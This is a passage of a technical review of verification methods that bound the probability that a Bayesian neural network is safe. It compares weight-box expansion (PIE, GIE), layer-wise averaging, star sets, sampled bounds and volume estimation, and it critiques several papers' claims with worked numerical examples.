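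The fixed value also undermines the study's comparison between averaging the clients' weights and multiplying their Gaussian densities. The certified bounds for the two rules differ by up to 3.9 percentage points. But when all the clients have the same standard deviations and equal influence, both rules produce the same distribution, whose mean is the average of the clients' means and whose variance is σ²/k. The difference must therefore come from randomness or from averaging over different sets of training runs, and it gives a rough idea of how much noise the other figures contain.

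Mohammadi and colleagues also built certificates from the clients' own boxes. They took one box from each client, averaged the boxes' edges, and verified the result. The probability that every client's weights fall in that client's box is the product of the boxes' masses. These certificates averaged only 22.5% to 46.9%.

Multiplying the masses has the same effect as increasing the number of weights. With five clients and 128 hidden units, the five boxes together restrict 508,850 weights, so with λ = 7 the product averages 0.927⁵ ≈ 0.68 even if the combined box is always safe. Sampling avoids this reduction by drawing a network from each client, averaging their weights and checking the result. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy is the same for five clients as for one.

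## Fitting the size of each weight box to the input

Batten and colleagues use the verifier to set the size of each box. They draw a weight vector as before, start with a small box around it, and enlarge the box for as long as the verifier accepts it. The boxes are therefore wider for images that allow it, and nobody has to guess the width in advance.

### Widening a box until verification fails

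The simpler of the two algorithms is Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE). In it, λ is the size of one step, and the half-width after j steps is jλ standard deviations. For each draw, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector w* from the posterior and set j = 1.
2. Run the verifier on the box w* ± jλσ.
3. If the verifier accepts the box, store it in place of the previous one, raise j by one, and go back to step 2.
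4. If the verifier rejects the box, add the last stored box to the collection and move on to the next draw.

The certified bound is the posterior mass of the collection, with overlaps counted once. If the very first box fails, the draw contributes nothing.

On the two-weight network, where an output of at most 1 is safe, the three draws from the earlier example give the following with a step of λ = 0.5:

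| Drawn (w₁, w₂) | Widest accepted half-width | Largest output in that box | Largest output one step later | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.339 |
| (0.3, −1.0) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.582 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.99 | 2.24 | 0.115 |

Together the boxes hold 0.787 of the posterior, compared with 0.619 for boxes with a fixed half-width of 1. The second draw gains because its box can be larger, and the third, which fixed-size sampling had to discard, now contributes a small box. This takes nine calls to the verifier instead of three.

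The step size also matters, though less than the box size did. Suppose that an image allows sampled boxes up to λ = 6.9 in the MNIST network with 101,770 weights. With steps of 1, the expansion stops at 6, where a box holds 0.11 of the posterior on average, although a box at 6.9 would hold 0.90. Smaller steps lose less but take more calls. Repeatedly halving the last step would recover most of the loss with a few extra calls, though the published algorithm does not do this. After the failure at 7, checks at 6.5, 6.75 and 6.875 would all succeed, and the last box would hold 0.89.

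Batten and colleagues point out that a larger λ could cut the number of steps PIE needed for a meaningful MNIST bound from eight to one, but the user would then have to search for a good λ again, and the coarser steps could lower the final bound.

### Stretching the box where the gradient allows it

A PIE box grows equally in every direction, measured in standard deviations. Yet raising a particular weight may make the prediction safer while lowering it makes it less safe. Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE) uses this. At each drawn weight vector, it computes the gradient of the safety margin s (for example y₇ − y₁) with respect to every weight, on the unaltered image. It then sets how far the box extends from the drawn value of weight i:

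upwards: jλσᵢ(1 + ρ) if ∂s/∂wᵢ ≥ 0, otherwise jλσᵢ

downwards: jλσᵢ(1 + ρ) if ∂s/∂wᵢ ≤ 0, otherwise jλσᵢ

The number ρ controls how much the box stretches. With ρ = 0.2, the box reaches 20% further on the harmless side of each weight. A weight with zero gradient gets the extra reach on both sides. ReLU networks have many such weights, because a weight that feeds a switched-off unit does not affect the output.

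In the two-weight network, the draw (0.6, 0.4) gives an output of 0.24, and raising either weight raises the output towards the limit of 1. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the guided box therefore extends 0.5 upwards and 0.6 downwards in both weights. Its worst corner is still (1.1, 0.9), with an output of 0.99, so the verifier accepts it. Its mass is 0.144, compared with 0.115 for the PIE box.

The gradient describes the network only near the drawn weights, and a unit that is off there can switch on when thousands of its weights move at once. The gradient is also computed only at the original image. A weight attached to a black pixel has zero gradient there, but it starts to matter once an attacker is allowed to brighten that pixel. In addition, the definition of s uses one rival label, while a digit has nine, so a direction that is harmless against one rival may be harmful against another. The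 bound is still valid because the verifier checks every box, but some stretching is wasted or makes the box fail sooner.

If every weight has a non-zero gradient, stretching a box can raise its mass, the fraction of the posterior it holds, to about the square root of the original value. When the mass is e⁻ᵐ, a random draw has roughly m weights outside the box on average. Stretching the harmless side without limit removes about half of these, so the mass rises to e^(−m/2). A centred box with a mass of 0.50 could reach 0.71, and one with 0.0016 could reach 0.04. A mass of 3 × 10⁻¹²⁰ would become about 10⁻⁶⁰, which is just as useless.

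Larger gains have to come from weights with zero gradient, since the box can grow on both sides of those. This appears to have happened for the CIFAR-10 image whose bound rose from 36.5% to 97.8% with ρ = 0.2, because the new bound is well above the square root of the old one, which is about 60%. If a single box produced each figure, m fell from 1.01 to 0.022, and by the same reasoning fewer than about one weight in twenty can have had a non-zero gradient.

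### Does expansion always beat a fixed size?

According to Proposition 3.1 in the paper, when the methods use the same sampled weights and the same λ, the bounds from PIE and GIE are always at least as high as the bound from fixed-size sampling and never exceed P_safe.

The second half holds because both algorithms collect only verified boxes. For PIE, the first half holds too. Its first check on each draw is the same check that fixed-size sampling makes. If the box passes, PIE keeps it or replaces it with a larger box that contains it, so PIE's collection covers everything that fixed-size sampling covers.

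GIE never checks the plain box w* ± λσ. Its first box is already stretched and can fail where the plain one passes. The proof for GIE is therefore not similar, although Batten and colleagues write only that it is.

The two-weight network provides a counterexample. With λ = 1, ρ = 0.2 and the single draw (−0.5, 0.8), fixed-size sampling checks a box with upper corner (0.5, 1.8), finds a largest output of 0.9, and certifies 0.339. The first weight is negative, so the output and both gradients are zero near this draw. GIE therefore stretches the box on all four sides, and its first box has upper corner (0.7, 2.0), where the output is 1.4. Every sound verifier must reject this box, and GIE certifies nothing. With all three draws from the earlier example, fixed-size sampling certifies 0.619 and GIE certifies 0.424.

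So the proposition is false for GIE as stated. Right after the proof, the paper warns that GIE need not beat PIE, because a large ρ can push the box into unsafe weights. The same reason applies to the comparison with fixed-size sampling, though the paper doesn't say so. An easy fix is to check the plain box first and keep it if the stretched box fails. This makes the proposition true and adds at most one call per draw.

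Even the correct half of the proposition is a weak guarantee, because PIE works best with a small step and the proposition compares it with fixed-size sampling at that same small size. With λ = 0.7 in the MNIST network, the fixed-size bound is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰. A more useful guarantee holds if the verifier is IBP, which accepts every smaller box inside a box it accepts. PIE with steps of 0.7 then reaches λ = 7 on every draw where a fixed size of 7 would have worked, so it does at least as well as that fixed size too.

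The proposition also assumes that one can compute the mass of overlapping boxes exactly. In the MNIST network, ten sampled boxes with λ = 7 each have a mass of about 0.93, and any two of them share at least 0.85 on average. Subtracting all 45 pairwise overlaps from the sum of their masses, as Wicker and colleagues do, would give a negative total. Batten and colleagues describe the full correction, which adds back the overlaps among three boxes, subtracts those among four, and so on. When the boxes are this wide, one can also report just the mass of the largest.

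PIE may call the verifier a dozen times per draw, while fixed-size sampling calls it once, so the same number of draws can require more computation with PIE. Experiments are needed to determine whether expansion is the better use of a given amount of computation.

### The experiment with equal numbers of verifier calls

Batten and colleagues gave all three methods the same limit on LBP calls per image, so fixed-size sampling could try more draws. Batten and colleagues also chose the box size for fixed-size sampling by grid search and corrected the error in that method's code. The MNIST figures are averages over 50 test images. In the table, 2x50 means two hidden layers of 50 units each, and the weight counts follow from the layer sizes.

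| Network | Random weights | ε | Fixed size (%) | PIE (%) | GIE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1x128 | 101,770 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST 1x256 | 203,530 | 0.025 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| MNIST 1x512 | 407,050 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST 2x256 | 269,322 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| MNIST 2x512 | 669,706 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| MNIST 2x1024 | 1,863,690 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
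| MNIST 2x50 | 42,310 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| MNIST 2x150 | 141,910 | 0.001 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10 convolutional | not listed | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

Expansion more than doubles the average bound for the networks with one hidden layer. This makes sense because extra draws add little. In the 1x128 network, ten boxes with λ = 6 cover about 0.67 of the posterior if all of them are safe, while ten successful steps of 0.7 around one draw produce a single box that covers about 0.93. Some of the gain may come from a poor grid of fixed sizes, since a well-chosen size should have done better than 22.0% on the 1x256 network.

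With two hidden layers, the gains are much smaller. On the 2x256 network, the difference of two percentage points is one image out of 50. PIE gains nothing on the 2x512 network, and all three methods certify nothing on the 2x1024 network. Batten and colleagues write that the new bounds are "often more than double" the old ones, which is true of three rows out of nine. In the abstract, they write that their bounds are up to 40% tighter, which matches neither the largest difference in the table, 32.4 percentage points, nor the largest ratio, 3.7.

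Gradient guidance adds between 0 and 4.5 points to PIE on MNIST and 8.5 on CIFAR-10. Most images score close to 0 or 1 with or without it, so the averages don't show how much it changes the score of individual images. In a separate test, Batten and colleagues varied ρ on several networks and found that the best value was always above zero but differed between networks. GIE therefore reintroduces a setting to tune, although the bound is valid for any value of ρ.

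It costs very little. Computing the gradients added 3.3% to the runtime for the 1x128 network and 0.2% for the 2x1024 network, because LBP gets slower with size faster than the gradient computation does. (The appendix labels these as timings for PIE, but only GIE needs gradients.)

### What ε = 0 means for the CIFAR-10 result

The paper's table lists an input perturbation of 0 for the CIFAR-10 network. Taken literally, this means the input region contains only the original image, so P_safe is the probability that a sampled network labels that image correctly. The 35.6% is a lower bound on this probability, averaged over images, and is not evidence of robustness to altered inputs.

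It is an odd benchmark for a verifier, because this probability can be estimated without verification, by drawing networks, running each on the image and counting the correct answers. The network's averaged prediction is right for 72% of the images, so the sampled estimate is probably not far below 72%. If so, even the best certificate guarantees only about half of that estimate.

The result is still useful as a test of the weight boxes. Bound propagation is exact for one fixed image and one fixed set of weights, so all the looseness must come from letting the weights vary. The network has five convolutional layers with fixed weights, followed by three layers with random weights, of 256, 64 and 10 units. Boxes over those three layers were enough to lose a large share of the posterior, even with an unperturbed image.

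### The remaining distance to the sampled estimates

For most of the BNNs, the PIE and GIE bounds were below the estimates that Batten and colleagues made from 50 sampled networks per BNN. The gap between the bounds and the true P_safe is probably even larger, because they checked the sampled networks with IBP, which rejects some safe networks and so lowers the estimates.

The comparison also slightly favours the certificates because they were computed with LBP, which is usually tighter than the IBP used for the estimates. In principle, a certificate could therefore exceed an estimate without any error. The estimates are mostly higher anyway, which suggests that the boxes lower the certificates by more than LBP raises them.

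### What a better-fitting box cannot fix

Expansion handles images that need different box widths by finding each image's limit, but it does not raise that limit. One of the three earlier images allows boxes only up to λ = 3, and it would still get a bound of practically zero.

One cause of the limit is that the whole box must be safe, including the corner where every weight takes its most harmful value. In the linear model with 10,000 equally influential weights, a centred PIE box would stop growing at λ = 0.03, with a mass of about 10⁻¹⁶²¹⁰. Stretching the harmless sides by 20% raises the mass only to about 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁹⁶, although P_safe is close to 1.

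A second cause is loose verification. The 1x512 network gets a PIE bound of 35.0% at ε = 0.025, while the 2x512 network gets only 22.0% at an ε 25 times smaller, although it has only 1.6 times as many weights. Loose verification does not explain the whole difference, because the 2x512 network is also more fragile: only 2% of its predictions survived the gradient attack, compared with 36% for the 1x512 network.

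The 2x1024 network supports the same conclusion. A sampled box needs λ ≈ 7.2 to hold half of the network's posterior, only slightly more than the 6.4 for the 1x128 network. The posterior is so narrow that a box of this size changes each weight by only about 0.00007. If boxes this small fail on every image, the verifier probably cannot certify the individual networks either, in which case no choice of box would help.

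The number of weights still matters. For an image that allows boxes up to a given λ, the mass falls exponentially as weights are added, as it does with a fixed size. Expansion avoids this decline only when the image also allows a wider box. In the three networks with one hidden layer, the PIE average fell from 56.9% to 50.0% and then to 35.0% as the layer doubled in size twice. Extra weights and looser bounds both lower the average, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

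Batten and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that methods of this kind, including their own, are "extremely sensitive to parameter count". They suggest a tighter verifier as a remedy, but this can help only to a degree, because the verifier in the linear model is already exact and the corner still limits the size of the box.

Both algorithms could also be improved easily by starting each expansion at the posterior mean instead of at a posterior draw. A box centered on the mean can hold as much probability as one centered on a draw while being only about 70% as wide.

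### Searching for the largest certified region

PIE and GIE fix the proportions of a box at the start and then only scale it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from a different field that adjusts each side of the box separately. The method is for retraining a network on new tasks without ruining its performance on old ones. Matthew Wicker, the first author of the fixed-size method, co-wrote the paper.

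The algorithm looks for a region of weight space around the current weights in which every network keeps a required accuracy on the old task. Training on the new task can then change the weights freely within that region. If an update pushes a weight out of its range, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest end of that range.

The region is again a box, but each weight has its own lower and upper end, and the optimiser sets all of them at once. The problem is to

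maximise the size of the box, subject to: the IBP bound on the worst accuracy in the box meets the requirement

IBP consists of simple arithmetic, so one can compute how its bound changes when either end of a range moves. The optimiser alternates between two steps. It first moves the ends of the ranges to maximise the box's size minus a penalty for breaking the requirement. It then adjusts the penalty's coefficient, raising it while the requirement is broken and lowering it when there is slack. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses a smooth substitute, the average probability that the network gives to the correct class.

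The search can end slightly outside the allowed region, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a fresh certificate for the final box using the real accuracy. An earlier method, InterContiNet, works in the opposite direction, starting with a large box that may be unsafe and shrinking it until it meets the requirement. They report that InterContiNet's ranges tend to collapse. In their timing test on MNIST split into tasks, their search took 13 seconds on average, compared with 52 for InterContiNet.

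Much of this would carry over to P_safe. One could start at the posterior mean, let every range vary separately, and require the IBP bound on the safety margin to be at least zero for all images in T. The margin already has a gradient, so no substitute would be needed. The certificate would also be simpler because P_safe for one image doesn't require a data sample, whereas the original method's requirement is on average accuracy over a whole task, which can only be estimated from a finite sample, with some chance of error.

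However, the measure of size would have to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their optimiser kept enlarging the box for 1,000 steps without converging, while the boxes most useful for learning the next task appeared early. The optimiser apparently widened the intervals for weights that hardly affect the output and kept those for important weights very narrow. They now save boxes during optimisation and stop early.

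Maximising posterior mass instead of volume would remove part of this problem, because the optimiser would gain almost nothing by widening ranges that already hold nearly all of the mass. Widening a centred range from 5 to 6 standard deviations on each side adds 20% to the volume of the box but less than a millionth to its mass. Widening one from 3 to 4 adds 0.26% to the mass, which is a large gain when multiplied across 100,000 weights.

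Narrow ranges, however, harm a certificate far more than they harm an update. A network can be retrained with most of its weights frozen. In one test, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues got the best accuracy on the second task, 73% compared with 20%, by freezing 82.5% of the weights and letting only those that mattered for that task change. In a BNN with a Gaussian posterior, a frozen random weight has a range of zero width, so the whole box has zero mass.

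This is a serious obstacle, because their method tends to freeze the early layers of deep networks. Uncertainty in an early layer passes through every later layer, and IBP overestimates it more at each one, so the optimiser can tighten the output bounds most by narrowing the early ranges. In the MNIST network with 128 hidden units, 100,480 of the 101,770 weights are in the first layer. If half of those could vary by only one standard deviation in each direction, the mass of the box would be below 10⁻⁸³⁰⁰, whatever the other ranges were.

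For their larger models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying and retraining only the last part of the network. The BNN equivalent is to make only the last layers random, which also reduces n.

A tighter verifier would allow wider weight boxes in the early layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues and Mohammadi and colleagues both compute the lowest possible score of the correct label and the highest possible score of each other label separately, then compare them. Subtracting one label's output weights from the other's before computing the limits, as Wicker and colleagues do, would make them tighter with almost no extra computation.

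Even a perfect optimiser with a perfect verifier could only find the best box. Its gain over PIE could be enormous when a few weights have most of the influence, but in the linear model with 10,000 equally influential weights, even the best box contains only about 10⁻²⁹⁰⁸ of the posterior. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention that their framework also allows zonotopes, regions with slanted sides that can follow a diagonal boundary more closely. However, the weights in a zonotope do not have independent ranges, so its posterior mass is not a simple product, and a certified bound would need another way to compute it.

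## Methods that do not add up weight boxes

Several methods avoid adding up box masses. Most of them bound something other than P_safe, so their results cannot directly replace a weight-box bound.

### Averaging one layer at a time

*BNN-DP* bounds a BNN's average output over the posterior for every input in T. For a classifier, the average output is the average probability of each class, so the bounds can prove decision robustness (that the class predicted from these averages stays the same throughout T).

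The "DP" stands for dynamic programming, which means solving a problem backwards in stages. Let Vₖ(z) be the average final output when the values in layer k are z, and let Wₖ be the random weights leaving that layer. With K hidden layers, and leaving out biases,

V_K(z) = average over W_K of h(W_K·z)

Vₖ₋₁(z) = average over Wₖ₋₁ of Vₖ(ReLU(Wₖ₋₁·z))

Here h converts the scores to class probabilities, or leaves them unchanged for regression. The last function in the sequence, V₀(x), is the average output for input x.

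The two-weight network ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁)) illustrates the recursion. Replacing a standard Gaussian's negative values with zero gives it an average of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, so when the hidden value is z, the output averages 0.399z. The hidden value also averages 0.399, so the overall average output is 0.399² ≈ 0.159.

In a larger network Vₖ is too complicated to compute exactly, so the method bounds it above and below with linear functions. The average of a linear function depends only on the average value of each unit. For fixed values in the previous layer, a unit's input is a sum of Gaussian weights times constants, so it is also Gaussian, with some mean m and standard deviation s. Its average after the ReLU is

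m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian and φ is its density. The method bounds this expression with linear functions of the previous layer's values and moves back one layer.

The number of weights matters much less here because hundreds of them combine into one m and one s. In the MNIST network with 128 hidden units and σ = 0.001, s is about 0.0094 for a typical digit. A weight box that holds 99.9% of the posterior needs λ = 5.7, which lets a unit's input move by 0.57 in either direction. *BNN-DP* also uses boxes, but they contain unit values instead of weights. A box that holds 99.9% of the probability for all 128 units extends only about 4.5 standard deviations, or 0.042, in either direction for each unit. Because Gaussian tails shrink quickly, the method can also bound the contribution from outside the box instead of treating it as lost.

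In a regression task with two inputs, the gap between the upper and lower bounds stayed at about 0.04 as a single hidden layer grew from 64 to 512 units. With three hidden layers, the gap rose from 0.48 to 14.2 as each layer grew from 64 to 256 units. So these methods avoid the exponential loss of probability mass, but their bounds still loosen with depth. Dividing the unit values into smaller boxes would tighten the bounds, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of units.

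An average can sometimes be used to bound a probability. The output of the two-weight network is never negative and averages 0.159, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1 with probability at most 0.159. P_safe is therefore at least 0.841, a much better bound than the 0.466 from the largest safe centred square. But this works only because T contains a single input. For a larger T, the same argument bounds the probability of a safe output at each input separately, and P_safe can be far lower than any of those probabilities.

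### Multipliers that are functions

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) had earlier bounded averages of this kind in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, using functional Lagrangian duality. Ordinary Lagrangian methods replace a constraint with a penalty multiplied by a number. Here the constraint links the distributions of values in neighbouring layers and has to hold for every possible value, so the multiplier is a function.

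In the two-weight network, let z be the hidden value and choose the multiplier c·z. Subtracting c·z from the output and adding it back doesn't change the average, which gives

average output ≤ max over z of (0.399 − c)·z + 0.399·c

The inequality holds because the average of the first part can't exceed its maximum. With c = 0.5, the maximum is zero and the bound is 0.20. With c = 0.399, the bound is exactly 0.159. Every multiplier gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can try many and keep the lowest bound. A deeper network has one function per layer, and the ideal choice is the Vₖ from the backward recursion.

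With c = 0.3, however, the first part grows without limit as z grows, so the bound is finite only if z has a largest value. The method therefore needs weights with a limited range. For a Gaussian posterior, *BNN-DP* applied the method with every weight cut off at three or five standard deviations and found that the cut at three covers only 0.1% of the posterior for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units. This agrees with the mass formula for a centred box, since the network has 2,545 weights with two inputs and one output, and 0.9973²⁵⁴⁵ is about 0.001.

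The cut at five loses much less. The MNIST comparison measured the largest pixel change ε for which each method could prove that the averaged prediction stays the same. The last column below gives the result of the centred-box formula for each network, assuming all its weights are random and independent.

| Hidden layers | *BNN-DP* | Functional Lagrangian, cut at 5σ | Posterior inside the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
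| 1x64 | 0.0150 | 0.0090 | 0.97 |
| 1x128 | 0.0145 | 0.0091 | 0.94 |
| 1x512 | 0.0131 | 0.0070 | 0.79 |
| 2x256 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 | 0.86 |
| 3x256 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | 0.82 |

The objection that the older method ignores most of the posterior is therefore right for the cut at three but not for the cut at five. The result can also be extended to the full posterior. If the average probability of the correct class is at least 0.9 inside a cut that holds 0.94 of the posterior, it is at least 0.94 · 0.9 ≈ 0.85 overall.

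On these fully connected networks, the backward recursion proved robustness to larger changes than the functional Lagrangian did, and took 15 seconds on average, compared with 859. The paper's introduction reports a speed-up of about three orders of magnitude for Fashion-MNIST, but the times in its table, 22 and 768 seconds, differ by a factor of 35. On convolutional networks, the recursion was still much faster but proved less. In one case it reached ε = 0.00065, while the functional Lagrangian reached 0.00112.

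Because both methods average over networks separately at each input, neither gives a lower bound on P_safe when T contains more than one image.

### Discarding networks outside a safe box

Lechner and colleagues change the BNN so that it rejects any weights drawn from outside their safe box around the posterior means. P_safe is therefore 1 for the new posterior but remains unknown for the original one.

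This suits their control systems, which run indefinitely. Suppose the controller draws a new network at every step and 99.9% of the posterior is safe. The chance of 1,000 safe draws in a row is 37%, and over unlimited time an unsafe draw is practically certain.

If the BNN rejects whole networks, the average number of draws per accepted network is one divided by the mass of the box. For the MNIST network with 101,770 weights, this gives:

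| λ | Mass of the box | Average draws per accepted network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁰ | 3 × 10¹¹⁹ |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 630 |
| 4.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.06 |

With λ = 3, the program would never finish. Redrawing only the weights that fall outside their ranges gives the same distribution and takes about 275 extra single-weight draws per network.

The more important drawback is lost uncertainty, and the mass of the box is a poor measure of how much is lost. Cutting off a Gaussian at three standard deviations on each side reduces its standard deviation by only 1.3%. A BNN restricted to the box with λ = 3 therefore has nearly the same spread in every weight as the original, even though the box's mass is too small to give a useful lower bound on P_safe. In the linear model with 10,000 equally influential weights and a margin of 3, however, the widest safe box has λ = 0.03. Restricting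 the posterior to that box leaves each weight with 1.7% of its original standard deviation, so the BNN is almost an ordinary network with fixed weights.

### Star sets and linear bounds

A tighter verifier can accept wider weight boxes. Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ModelStar*, verify networks whose weights may each vary within a range, as they might after rounding or a hardware fault. They use star sets, which describe a set of values as

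c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ

where c is a centre, each vⱼ is a fixed direction, and the numbers αⱼ satisfy a list of linear inequalities. To include a varying weight, the method makes its deviation one of the αⱼ.

Like LBP, star sets keep track of which values vary together, so shared terms can cancel.

For one image and one layer with varying weights, the star set describes that layer's output exactly. If the layer has 256 inputs and 256 units, the set needs only 256 directions to represent all 65,536 varying weights, because each weight affects only one of the layer's units. Later ReLUs make the set somewhat looser. If two layers vary, their deviations multiply each other, and the method has to enclose the products in a larger set.

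Zubair and colleagues tested a network with five hidden layers on 200 MNIST images. When each weight in the first layer could change by 0.03% of the layer's range (its largest weight minus its smallest), they verified 189 images, while an earlier method based on linear bounds verified 52. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) include the method in a general verification tool. With changes of 0.2% in the fourth layer, they verified 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for the earlier method. They report that the computation is much slower when layers are wide or when weights vary in several layers.

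These results don't involve a posterior, but one can convert them into bounds on P_safe. A centred box over 65,536 weights holds half the posterior at λ = 4.4. If the fourth layer's weights were independent Gaussians with standard deviations of 0.045% of the layer's range, a change of 0.2% would correspond to λ = 4.4, and each of the 69 verified images would have a certified lower bound of about 0.5. This bound applies only to the unaltered images and to a BNN with one random layer. The box's posterior mass still depends on the number of random weights, because star sets tighten the check on a box without changing the box.

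*Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks*, by Bondalakunta and Prabhakar, extends star sets to networks whose weights and biases are all ranges. This is closer to the problem of checking a weight box, but here too, another method must calculate the probability mass.

LBP offers a way around the worst corner. For each rival digit j, it can produce a linear function ℓⱼ(w) that never exceeds y₇ − yⱼ for any weights in the box and any image in T. The weight-box methods discard the whole box if ℓⱼ is negative anywhere inside. But a linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian, so one could calculate how often it is negative and subtract only that:

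P_safe ≥ mass of the box − sum over j of P(ℓⱼ(w) < 0)

In the linear model with 10,000 weights, a box with λ = 6 holds 0.99998 of the posterior, and the margin is negative with probability 0.00135. The bound is therefore 0.9986, compared with about 10⁻²⁹⁰⁸ from the best safe box. The region counted as safe is the box with its unsafe corners cut off along flat, slanted boundaries. In a real network the gain would be smaller, because LBP's linear functions get looser as the box gets wider. The box still would not have to be safe at every corner.

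There is no standard test on which to compare such ideas. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 30 benchmarks, and none of the 23 they describe has random weights. The names of the other seven, such as "adaptive cruise control" and "monotonic ACAS Xu", don't suggest random weights either. ("BNN" does appear in the report, but there it means a binary neural network.)

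The competition is still relevant to sampled estimates, which need a verifier for ordinary networks. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. A verifier this strong would leave fewer safe networks unproved than IBP does.

### Letting samples set the ranges

LBP needs a range for each unit's input before it can replace the ReLU with linear bounds, and a wide range makes those bounds loose. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which estimates these ranges by running the network on random inputs from T and recording the lowest and highest value at each unit. LBP then uses the estimated ranges.

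The sample size comes from a result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. If N inputs are drawn at random, the chance that more than a fraction 1 − R of all inputs give a value above the sample's maximum is at most Rᴺ. For R = 0.999 and a 1% chance of error, N is 4,603. The same calculation gives a lower limit on P_safe when every sampled network is safe.

Wilks's result limits how many inputs exceed the sampled maximum, but not how far they exceed it. Marzari and colleagues therefore also bound the excess, using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large and small values. With at least 99% confidence, their method certified pixel changes up to 3.31 times as large as one other probabilistic method did, and up to 2.26 times as large as another.

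PT-LiRPA keeps the weights fixed, so it doesn't estimate P_safe, but it could check each network in a sampled estimate. If it wrongly passes at most 1% of unsafe networks, the lower limit on P_safe has to drop by at most about one percentage point.

Estimating the worst case from random inputs is risky, however. Take a hidden unit with 784 weights of size 0.05, and let each pixel change by up to 0.025. An attacker who chooses every pixel can raise the unit's input by 784 · 0.05 · 0.025 = 0.98. If the pixels change at random, their effects mostly cancel, and the largest increase among 4,603 images is typically about 0.07. The guarantee therefore depends on extrapolating correctly from 0.07 to 0.98.

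P_safe allows this kind of cancellation for the weights, but not for the pixels.

### Measuring volume along random directions

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates a related quantity, the amount of weight space containing networks that behave like a given trained network. In the main experiments, a network counts as similar if its predictions differ from the original's by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence, averaged over a dataset.

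They start at the trained weights, pick a random direction u, and use binary search to find the distance r(u) at which the behaviour differs too much. In n dimensions, the volume of the region is

volume = (A/n) · average over u of r(u)ⁿ

where A is the surface area of a sphere with radius 1. The formula adds up thin cones that start at the trained weights. It counts only points that can be reached in a straight line without leaving the region.

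Averaging r(u)ⁿ over random directions gives an unbiased estimate, but in high dimensions nearly every result is far too low. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with n = 1,000, half of its axes 1 unit long and half 10 units long, measured from the centre. Its volume is that of a sphere with radius √10, or 3.16. In a typical random direction, however, the boundary is only about 1.41 units from the centre, because the short axes limit the distance. The estimate is therefore too small by a factor of (3.16/1.41)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁵². The estimate is unbiased only because very rare directions along the long axes give enormous values, and no practical sample includes them. With 101,770 dimensions and the same proportions, the factor would be about 10³⁵⁷⁸⁷.

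Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling more often in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions from statistics that Adam, a common training algorithm, already computes. They also replace plain volume with probability under the distribution used to set the weights before training. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000. The estimates fall during training and are lower for a network deliberately trained to generalise badly.

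By Markov's inequality, the estimate has at most a 1% chance of being more than 100 times too high, so dividing it by 100 gives a lower limit with 99% confidence. This limit isn't a certificate, because the method tests a finite number of lines, which have no volume, and can't guarantee anything about the networks between them. The method also measures average behaviour on a dataset, so a network could count as similar and still fail on an altered image.

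One could adapt the method to P_safe by starting at the posterior mean, measuring distance in posterior standard deviations, and letting r(u) be the distance at which a network first becomes unsafe on T in direction u. Each direction would then contribute the probability that a posterior draw is closer to the mean than r(u). This probability is between 0 and 1, so rare directions could no longer dominate the average. In the MNIST network, almost every draw is between 317 and 321 standard deviations from the mean, so a direction would contribute nearly 1 if r(u) is above 321 and nearly 0 if it is below 317. The adapted method would be almost the same as drawing a network from the posterior and checking whether it is safe, except that every network on the line between the draw and the mean must be safe too.
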